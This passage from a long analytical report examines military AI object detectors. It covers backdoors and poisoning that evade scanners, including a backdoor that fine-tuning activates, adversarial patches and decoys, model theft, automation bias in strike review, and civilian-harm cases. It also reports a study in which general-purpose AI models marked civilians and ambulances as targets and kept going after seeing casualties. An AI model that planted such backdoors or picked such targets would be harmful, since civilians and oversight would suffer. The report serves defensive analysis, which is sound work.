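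One of the data-only methods in the comparison is especially relevant to war because it doesn't change the labels. It pastes the trigger onto empty background, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. The detector then missed 32 to 38 percent of objects marked with the trigger, and a version with triggers of varying size raised this to 55 to 80 percent. An enemy could try something similar without a computer by leaving orange panels on empty ground where drones often film, then fixing the same panels to launchers. Nobody appears to have tested this with real panels and drone footage, and it would work only if the panels appeared in enough of the images the army selects for training.

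### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary test uses images like those the army expects to see, and almost none of them contain the trigger. If a test set contains 100 launchers, none with an orange square, a backdoored detector with 90 percent recall still finds about 90. Even if two of the launchers had orange squares, recall would fall only to about 88 percent. The recall of a detector without a backdoor would often differ by more than that between two sets of 100 launchers.

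The six-point drop in DINO's mAP is larger, but a buyer could detect it only by comparing the model with a clean one trained the same way. An army that receives one finished detector from one contractor has no clean model to compare it with.

Specialised scanners look for the backdoor directly. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. One searches the model's weights for statistical oddities, which is fast but works badly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards to find a pattern that would set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful in their programme, but it needs much more computing. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), most published defences assume that each image has a single label, so they do not carry over to object detectors, which report many objects at once.

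A defender can also scan the images before training. TNO's tool compresses each image and rebuilds it with a network trained on ordinary photographs, which reproduces unusual patches badly. When given one clean and one poisoned image from the military collection, the tool rated the poisoned one as more suspicious 94 percent of the time if the patch was 25 pixels wide. With ten-pixel patches on COCO, it did no better than chance. Liezenga and colleagues doubted that patches so small could do much harm, but a ten-pixel patch produced the 39 percent in their own attack results. The tool would also be useless if the attacker used a mug or an umbrella instead of a patch, because such objects appear in ordinary photographs.

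### A backdoor in a public model

Fine-tuning often erases a backdoor because it changes the model's weights, but *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. An army could therefore activate a hidden backdoor in a public model by training it on the army's own trusted images.

To imitate the victim, they first fine-tuned several copies of an ordinary model on aerial photographs, then computed a trigger that worked on all the copies. They then trained the model simultaneously to recognise aerial scenes and to respond to the trigger, so that both abilities relied on the same learned features. Finally, they trained it to suppress its response to the trigger. When the victim fine-tuned the model on clean images, the response returned.

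The model had to sort aerial scenes into 45 types, and the trigger was supposed to make it label any scene a "parking lot". The trigger almost never worked before fine-tuning. Afterwards it worked on 87 percent of images, while accuracy on clean images was 93 percent. Before fine-tuning, the model labeled only 2 percent of clean aerial scenes correctly, about as many as by guessing, so the trigger's low success rate at that stage is not very impressive. For the same reason, an army testing the downloaded model on aerial scenes would have learned very little.

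Before fine-tuning, two standard scanners flagged none of the five released models. After fine-tuning, one scanner flagged one model but pointed to the wrong classes. Removing rarely used parts of a fine-tuned model cut the trigger's success rate to 20 percent but also cut the model's accuracy to 62 percent. Further training on clean images restored the accuracy but raised the trigger's success rate to 48 percent. A scanner designed for one family of models, CLIP, caught all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the trigger's success rate to 2 percent.

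This attack cannot yet hide a launcher, because the models labelled whole scenes rather than drawing boxes around objects, and the trigger was a digital pattern across the entire image, which nobody could paint on a vehicle. The attacker also has to guess the victim's task. When the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the victim trained on handwritten digits, the backdoor disappeared. But it is easy to guess that an army will look for vehicles from the air, and when the victim used a different collection of aerial scenes, the attack still worked 40 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model.

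### What a leak gives away

A leaked training set reveals which objects the detector was trained to find and under what conditions. If it contains no images of launchers in snow, the enemy can move its launchers when it snows. The enemy can also use the images to train a stand-in model and test disguises on it.

An enemy with a stolen model can photograph its own trucks under different nets and paints, run the pictures through the model and see exactly how each covering changes the detection scores. It can also look for what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. These come from shortcuts the model takes, such as recognising trucks by the pale sand around them, and an enemy may be able to exploit them like a planted trigger.

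A captured drone could be more useful to an enemy than the model alone. It may also contain the confidence threshold, the tracker's rules and the camera, whose image processing can determine whether a printed pattern works. With all of these, the enemy could test a disguise through every stage from the lens to the steering correction.

### RAND's test of what an attacker needs to know

RAND's researchers tried to measure how much such knowledge is worth. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, with 73 percent accuracy. They then altered every pixel by a standard formula:

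*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture, *L* is the model's error and ∇*L* comes from the same pixel-by-pixel calculation that produces a patch. The attack changes every pixel's value by the same small amount *ε*, up or down, whichever increases the error. An attacker without the target model's weights calculates the changes on a stand-in model and hopes that they also fool the target model.

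| What the attacker has | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the network's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The exact weights | 8% |

An attacker who had stolen everything reduced the detector's accuracy by 65 points, but one who had stolen nothing still reduced it by 55. In this test, secrecy alone would not have protected the detector. The table also suggests that training data deserves almost as much protection as weights, because an attacker with the data and the design did nearly as much damage as one with the weights. The design is often easy to guess because so many developers use the same few published networks.

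Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test was too simple to settle the matter for military detectors. The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and the network had to classify the object but not locate it. The test was also easy for the attacker with no inside knowledge. Its training pictures closely resembled the target's, and in the one case the report describes where it guessed the design wrong, it used a network of the same kind with half as many layers. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. The differences between two armies' data would be much larger than a blur.

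Altering every pixel also makes the attack unusually strong, since a physical pattern covers only part of the scene. Knowledge of the target seems to matter more for physical attacks, which leave less room for error. Du's patches for one version of YOLO worked poorly against the next, and the radio attack on drone detectors was considerably weaker when computed without the target's design. RAND's figures therefore probably understate the value of secrecy in the field. RAND advises the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first, but adds in an endnote that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment and that the Pentagon should weigh the cost of protecting them. That is sensible if the defender expects secrecy only to delay an attacker. A detector that is safe only while its weights stay secret is a poor choice for a drone that will crash behind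 enemy lines, where the enemy could recover them.

### Keeping spare models in reserve

If an enemy steals a model, the defender can switch to a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender splits the training data into equal parts, trains an independent model on each and puts only one into service. When theft seems likely, the defender discards that model and replaces it with another. The enemy's copy then no longer matches the model in service and can serve only as a stand-in for it.

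The reserve models did worse than a single model. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, one model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy, while three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10 to 12 percent. Training every reserve model on all the data would avoid this loss but make the reserves closely resemble the stolen model. RAND's table shows that an attacker with the right data and design, but not the weights, reduced accuracy to 10 percent.

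As a rough estimate, a reserve model is worth having when the chance that the enemy has the weights is above 70 percent. If *p* is that chance, a single model keeps on average 8*p* + 18(1 − *p*) percent accuracy under attack. A reserve model keeps about 11 percent, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.7. This estimate assumes that the defender notices every theft in time and ignores the lower accuracy of the smaller models when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend reserves only where theft is very likely.

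Models on weapons that fly into enemy territory are very likely to be stolen, and the owner at least knows when a drone has not returned. But an army that loses drones every day and replaces the model after each loss would use up three models within a week.

### What captured drones have revealed

Most of what has been publicly reported from captured drones is hardware. In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence took apart a Shahed-136 shot down in Sumy region and found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). Such a computer can run a detector, but finding the computer does not show that a detector was installed. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the same camera and computer can also be used to navigate with images loaded before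 the flight. The article describes recognition of armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable but is cautious about Ukraine's statement that the V2U selects its own targets.

The clearest public case of recovered recognition software is still the unencrypted code that Ukrainian officials described after the Zaporizhzhia attack. No public account describes anyone running the recovered model on pictures of disguised targets or measuring its recall. Ukraine would learn more from those tests than from a list of the drone's intended targets.

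No case of a poisoned or backdoored detector on a battlefield is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a miss caused by a backdoor looks like an ordinary miss, and an army that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

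## How detection errors reach strike decisions

A detector's mistake causes harm only when a person or a weapon acts on it. In most current systems a person still approves the strike, and armed forces usually cite that approval when critics raise concerns about faulty detectors. A reviewer who has time to look can catch false alarms, but is much less likely to catch misses, because reviewers usually see only what the software flagged.

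### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose the detector in the launcher example marks a timber lorry as a launcher. An analyst opens the report and looks at the video, and perhaps a radar image. If the analyst accepts the label, the lorry's coordinates go onto a list of possible targets, and other staff compare them with maps, intercepted messages and lists of protected sites. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. People late in this chain may see only an entry labelled "launcher", without the video and possibly without the score of 0.71.

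The detector in the example also leaves 9,415 of the 10,000 vehicles unmarked, and 10 of those are launchers. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 157 hours to check the unmarked vehicles, compared with about ten hours for the 585 reports.

When a detector misses a launcher, the error usually prevents a strike, but missed detections can also contribute to strikes. If staff use a detector to look for civilians near a target and it misses a family in a courtyard, they have one less reason not to fire.

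Review also weakens quickly when people approve reports without checking them. In the invented figures below, an analyst approves some of the 585 reports unchecked. In the reports the analyst examines properly, they accept 90 percent of real launchers and reject 90 percent of other vehicles.

| Reports approved unchecked | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
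|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| One in five | 83 | 139 | 63% |
| Half | 86 | 272 | 76% |
| All | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Approving one report in five without checking it nearly triples the wrong approvals and adds only two launchers to the correct ones. The first row probably overstates the analyst's accuracy, since a lorry that the detector mistakes for a launcher may also look like one to a tired person.

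### Approval under time pressure

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), summarising an American report on the hearing, adds that software that identifies targets and recommends strikes leaves less time for anyone to intervene and makes it hard to tell whether the operator made a meaningful judgement about the target. The person deciding needs enough time, information and authority to make a real choice.

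The notice for what was apparently the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Some members of Congress are less worried. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman of the House Armed Services Committee was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. Wittman and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can approve every strike and still have too little time to catch mistakes.

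Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, repeats a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that approval of targets in Gaza had shrunk to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. The system in that report, Lavender, ranked people using data about them and did not detect objects in images, so the case is better evidence about rushed reviewers than about detectors.

### Experiments on automation bias

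Automation bias means giving a machine's suggestion too much weight. It can lead people to act on a wrong prompt, or to miss something because the machine didn't prompt them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that announced events and some without. The aid was usually right, and students could check it against the gauges, which were always accurate.

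When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The first result suggests that when a detector misses a target, an analyst relying on it can do worse than one working without a detector. But the gauges were easy to read, and unaided students hardly ever missed anything. Analysts watching hours of drone video miss a great deal without help, so a detector may help them more than the same loss of attention hurts them.

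Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied a task closer to a strike decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers flying a simulated armed drone saw a quick series of images, each marked as friend or foe. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, classified it from memory and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, volunteers usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it, no better than chance.

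The task deliberately left people unsure, and the volunteers were not trained soldiers. An analyst who can replay a video has better grounds for resisting bad advice than they had, but one with four seconds and a blurred infrared picture may be in much the same position.

Prompts also affect what people notice elsewhere in a scene. In the two experiments in *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull asked people to find targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed some of them out. The prompts helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The size of this distraction depended on the type of display, so better design might reduce it.

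People sometimes trust machines too little. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet et al., 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students showed a general bias towards relying on themselves. The researchers attributed this to people expecting automation to be perfect and losing faith in it once they see it fail. The analysts in Somalia who stopped using Maven's flickering boxes behaved similarly.

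Experience with AI may partly determine whether people trust it too much or too little. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting tool could therefore move a sceptical beginner into the group most likely to over-trust it. However, the study surveyed the general public, and nobody has published a comparable test of analysts using Maven.

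### The van at Barisha

There is little evidence from real strikes, partly because armed forces rarely disclose which ones used AI. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* reports that The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian killed in a US airstrike that officials acknowledged AI had assisted. But according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI was involved. If the Pentagon keeps no record of which strikes used AI, its investigators cannot trace a mistaken strike back to a detection error.

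The strike near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, is the most detailed public case of a machine detection leading to an attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, where most American surveillance was focused. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book.

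The vehicle, about 300 metres from the raid, was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

On this account, the detector correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Somebody then had to judge whether the people inside were a threat, which the label "vehicle" does not indicate. A test that counted correct bounding boxes would have scored this detection as a success.

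The detection still seems to have mattered, because the observers had not seen the vehicle and might otherwise have left it alone. Better detection can therefore cause civilian deaths if judgement does not improve with it. The public record does not include what the commander saw, how long the decision took or whether anything besides the vehicle's position made it look hostile, so it is not possible to tell whether automation bias played any part at Barisha.

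### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which The Intercept published with Airwars in November. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
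|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike. The change in the last row, from roughly nine strikes in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

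Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Around the same time, his administration loosened the requirement that American forces be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI.

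Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, since it was meant partly to find more targets and find them faster. But it cannot have contributed much while analysts in Somalia had stopped using it. The public count does not separate the strikes Maven assisted from the rest.

The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, but not the stronger claim that Maven increased it. To test that claim, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes made under the same rules without it.

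### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 182.

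The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that sources briefed on the early findings of the US military investigation told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

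Later reports explained how the old information had remained uncorrected. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) relayed these details from American press reports quoting US officials.

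In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the strike on the Iranian school, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, that account attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The article's headline names only AI, so it gives AI a larger role than the list does.

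Some Central Command staff reportedly overrelied on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If the officials are right, people took the absence of a warning to mean that the information had been checked. The students who trusted an aid when it gave no alert made a similar error, but the Maven Smart System may never have been meant to give such warnings.

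The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile completely. In one, officials ignored a platform's alerts. In the other, staff waited for a system to flag problems, but it did not. The accounts may describe different software or different people, and both depend on anonymous sources. In July, lawmakers demanded the release of the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

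The public findings point to an old database entry that nobody corrected. None indicates that a detector picked out the school or mistook it for a military building. The same kind of error happened long before Maven. According to TRT World, flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, and the CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

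Automated targeting may still have contributed to the Minab school strike by producing targets faster than people could recheck them. The campaign struck an average of about 340 targets per day. If rechecking each one took two hours, a figure assumed here for illustration, the work would take 680 hours, or 85 eight-hour shifts, every day. Software that produces targets faster adds to this workload unless it also speeds up the checking. The public evidence does not establish that the workload kept anyone from rechecking the school's file, which was years old.

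### General-purpose models as target spotters

Some forces now add general-purpose AI models, which can read text and interpret images, to the software around their detectors. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 such models for Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026).

In the first of three tasks, the models marked targets in pictures from attack, bomber and observer drones. The researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. In the second task, a model surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. Each positive report led to a strike, and the model was then shown the result. The third task used real satellite images of the part of Minab where the school stands beside the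 military complex.

Jaff and Ozerov report that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers in the drone pictures. Many also marked the school. In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations in one run, and pictures of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets immediately and that refusals by the others were not a reliable safeguard.

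These are failures to select lawful targets, which differ from a detector's false alarms. A model that marks an ambulance as a target may have identified it correctly and marked it anyway. In the survey task, a model that reported a person had usually detected one, so a correct observation led to a strike, as at Barisha.

Vals AI states that it did not establish how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon. Jaff and Ozerov did not set out to measure how accurately the models chose targets, whether those choices would be lawful in war, or how the models would perform in actual American military work. Most of the drone scenes were generated images. The results are a good reason not to use a general-purpose model to check a detector, since it may approve strikes on people a reviewer is supposed to protect. The tests did not measure how often this would happen in service, or whether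 a hurried officer looking at the same pictures would do better.

The Minab task shows that current models can repeat the error when given images of the place, but it is not evidence that a model made the error in February.

### Whether detectors can protect civilians

Supporters of machine detection argue that human review without it is also deadly. ARI, a US policy group, wants prompt attention to the risks, but its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for AI in targeting and decision support because it processes information at a scale no human team can match. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* records the related claim that these tools may reduce commanders' mental burden. An analyst with less video to watch might also look more carefully at the important footage.

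A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a strong example of human error in identifying a target. People had watched a white car for hours and concluded that it carried explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's review attributed the error to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. It also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch, although a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time.

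A detector set to find people might have put a box around that child. The best public evidence of this is the earlier case of the shepherd, whom Maven found much faster than an analyst had. But that case is a single video that the Maven team ran through the software afterwards, with no count of how often the software missed people in similar footage. It shows that a detector can sometimes find a person faster than an analyst, but it can't be used to estimate how often detectors would prevent civilian deaths.

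A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". No public study supports this claim by comparing strikes made with and without the software. Such a study might find a benefit, since detectors don't get tired or interpret footage to fit an existing suspicion.

Much of the risk depends on how a force uses the time that detection software saves. If the software cuts the search for a target from an hour to ten minutes, staff can spend the other 50 minutes checking who is nearby, or they can find five more targets. Maven was partly intended to increase the number of targets, which makes the second use more likely in a fast campaign.

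If staff stop looking for civilians themselves because a detector shows none, its misses falsely reassure them. The detector helps most when it can only add a reason to stop a strike, and an empty screen never counts as permission to fire.

### What an enemy gains from a predictable review

An enemy who knows how people check detections can design decoys to fool the reviewer as well as the detector. The crudest approach is to use decoys to lengthen the analyst's queue. If staff trust any report that two kinds of sensor confirm, a decoy that reproduces both signatures will receive less scrutiny and pass through review faster than one that appears on a single sensor.

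An enemy can also use decoys to teach reviewers to distrust a detector's reports. If analysts have rejected 40 reports from the same wood because every one turned out to be a decoy, they will probably spend much less time on the forty-first, even if it is a real launcher. The experiments on distrust suggest why this might work. Analysts can therefore discard a detector's correct reports even when its recall is excellent.

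A false alarm can help the enemy more than a missed detection if it leads to an attack on the wrong people. An enemy who expects strikes to be approved quickly could place a cheap plywood decoy near civilians and publicise their deaths if it is attacked. The force that fired would still have been responsible for checking whether civilians were near the target.

No public case shows an enemy studying an AI-assisted review and deliberately exploiting it in these ways. The closest example is the wooden decoys of HIMARS launchers in Ukraine, which passed whatever checks Russian forces made between a drone crew's sighting and the launch of a cruise missile. Those checks seem to have relied mainly on people.

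A force can make its review less predictable by varying which reports get a second look and by sending analysts a random sample of what the detector did not mark. In the launcher example, checking a tenth of the unmarked vehicles would take about 16 hours and find one missed launcher on average. A staff approving hundreds of targets a day may decide it cannot spare the time, and an enemy who guesses this can concentrate on fooling the detector.

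## Making detectors more robust and testing them under attack

An army relies heavily on its detector if it cannot spare people to look for vehicles the detector misses. Developers can make a detector harder to fool, but this usually makes it somewhat slower or less accurate. The improvement is hard to measure because a defence that works against one adversarial patch may fail against another, and few tests resemble a battlefield.

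### What a test score covers

Accuracy on ordinary data, adversarial robustness and mission reliability are different measurements, though people often treat them as one. Accuracy on ordinary data measures how well a detector finds objects when nobody interferes. Adversarial robustness measures how well it keeps doing so under a specified attack, such as a printed patch of a given size on a car roof. Mission reliability is the share of missions in which the whole system, including the tracker, the other sensors and the people, does its job.

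A detector can do very well on ordinary data and badly under attack. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a car detector on pictures from a camera above a street. Its average confidence in the cars was 0.96 on ordinary pictures and 0.14 when the cars carried a patch computed to fool that detector. A detector with the team's defence scored 0.92 on ordinary pictures and 0.62 under attack, so a buyer who compared only the ordinary scores would have chosen the less robust detector.

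Test results also depend on the choice of metric. With the patch on the cars, the fine-tuned detector's average precision was still 95 percent. Average precision stays high as long as the detector assigns the cars higher confidence than anything else in the picture, even if the cars get 0.14 and everything else gets 0.05. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, the software would have discarded most of the cars. RAND's digital patch on the Humvee had the opposite effect, as mAP collapsed while recall hardly changed.

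A detector's per-frame recall, with or without a patch, doesn't show how reliably a mission will find its target. Suppose a patch cuts recall on a launcher from 90 to 40 percent of frames. If the misses are scattered, the tracker will still find the launcher within seconds, but if each miss lasts a whole flight, 60 percent of flights will miss it.

A robustness score also holds only for the attacks that the testers tried. A commander needs to know the worst result that any available attack could produce, but testers can try only some of those attacks, so the true figure may be lower than the measured one. Wang and colleagues showed this by varying the attack on their own defence. When the program lowered the average score instead of the highest one, the detector's confidence in the cars fell from 0.62 to 0.52. When it started from random colours instead of a patch that had fooled an undefended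 detector, confidence fell to 0.48. An attack that combined these changes might lower it further.

Some defences look strong only because they disrupt the attacker's calculation. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change in colour may not affect the score, so the program that computes a patch can't calculate which way to change the colour. The weakness remains, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the patch using a smooth approximation of it. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defence works.

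### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the detector during training, so that it learns from the attacks. The standard formula for adversarial training is

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *Δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is the correct list of boxes and labels, and *f* is the detector with weights *θ*. The attacker's change to the picture is *δ*, and *Δ* is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example any pattern of colours within one square metre of roof. *L* is the detector's error, and E is the average over the training pictures.

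The inner "max" finds the permitted change that increases the error on each picture the most. The outer "min" finds the weights that minimize the average of those worst errors. In practice, a program computes a harmful patch while holding the weights fixed, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the patched picture, and then repeats both steps with the new weights.

This takes a lot of computing. If the program needs ten steps to compute each patch, every training step takes about 11 times as much computing as usual. RAND's detectors took one to eight hours to train, so the same runs would take 11 to 88 hours. That would rule out the overnight retraining that Maven's contractors managed in 2022, unless the army had far more processors.

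Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues, whose own method competes with it, cite earlier work in which it cut accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20 percent, and a version for object detectors that lost 36 percent of its mAP. They tried two versions on their street pictures and found them highly unstable, with bad results in every setting. They had only 780 training pictures and give no figures for these runs, so their result is weak evidence about what an army with a large collection could achieve.

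An enemy who knows about the training can choose an attack outside *Δ*. A detector trained on square roof patches has no particular protection against strips on the ground or zebra stripes over the whole truck. The developers can widen *Δ* to include these, but the detector then has more to learn and will probably lose more accuracy on unaltered images.

### Removing the pattern before detection

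Another defence is to find the patch and blank it out before the detector processes the picture. One tool, PAD, looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and compress differently from them. It needs no examples of patches, unlike a neural network trained to recognise particular ones.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, PAD barely lowered the detector's confidence on ordinary pictures, from 0.96 to 0.94. But it gave little protection against a patch computed for an undefended detector, raising confidence only from 0.36 to 0.48. Covering a patch also does not restore the part of the roof beneath it. In one picture with two patched cars, a version of PAD found and covered only one patch, and the detector still missed that car.

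The researchers suspect that the tool registered a nearby building site as more unusual than the patch. An attacker could exploit this by making the pattern smoother or by parking beside clutter. An attacker might also cover a truck in something that looks like a patch, so that the tool blanks out the truck. The tool should therefore report every area it blanks out, since a large blank on a road is worth an analyst's attention.

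Compressing the image removes fine speckle with less computation. SHIELD, a defence that uses compression, worked well against patches of random colours but barely helped against patches computed to fool the detector. The computed patches consist of broad areas of colour, which remain visible after compression, just as they do when filmed from a distance.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND shuffled the pixels of small photographs before the model processed them. This made attacks much less effective, regardless of how much the attacker knew about the model, but the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 20 percent. The defense also depends on the shuffling being hard for an enemy to copy, and a captured drone would probably contain the instructions for it.

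### Running the detector at several scales

RAND recommends a defense that exploits the sensitivity of patches to size. The defender would enlarge and shrink each frame, run a separate model suited to each scale, and combine the results. Based on the desert experiment, Zhang and colleagues predict that a patch that fools the detector at one scale is very unlikely to fool it at all of them, and that a disagreement between the models would at least prompt a human review. They did not test the combined system.

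Three models need about three times as much computing as one, which is a serious burden on a small drone. False alarms also add up if the software accepts a report from any of the models, as they did with three sensors. They would probably add up less than with the sensors because all the models process the same picture, but for the same reason the models are more likely to miss the same launcher.

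For a force that cannot use several models, Zhang and colleagues suggest a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale. The enemy would then need a very large patch, and the sensor could stay farther away. But such a model has fewer pixels to work with, so it may miss more launchers that carry no patch.

An attacker who expects several scales can compute the pattern over a wider range of sizes, but this usually makes it weaker at each one. A 2024 experiment at TNO showed that an attack inside the camera's network avoids this trade-off. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf trained a YOLOv3 detector on infrared video of nine military and civilian vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck. They then computed one faint pattern to lay over the whole frame, changing each pixel by at most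 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

They computed the pattern from vehicles 1,500 metres away and tested it on vehicles between 1,000 and 4,500 metres away. At the other distances, the pattern cut the median mAP by more than 95 percent, although the nearest vehicles looked 4.5 times as large as the farthest. A pattern computed from only two of the vehicles had the same effect on the other seven.

This result suggests that one detector can have the same weakness for near and distant vehicles, so models for different scales may fail together more often than RAND expects if developers train them on the same pictures. It does not refute RAND's advice about printed patches, because the attacker needs the exact model and access to the image stream, and the pattern covers the frame at a fixed size however far away the vehicle is. Enlarging or shrinking the frame would also change the pattern and might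 weaken it.

### Guarantees for small patches

All the defences so far have been shown to work only in tests, and a better attack can still defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a stated size, whatever its colours, can hide an object.

A simple defense against adversarial patches uses masks. In a hypothetical example, the frame is 640 pixels square and the enemy can use one patch up to ten pixels across. The software makes many copies of the frame and blacks out a different 20-pixel square in each, moving the square ten pixels at a time. At least one square will cover the patch completely, wherever it is. The software keeps any box that the detector draws in at least one copy, so the patch cannot hide a truck that the detector finds when the patch is covered.

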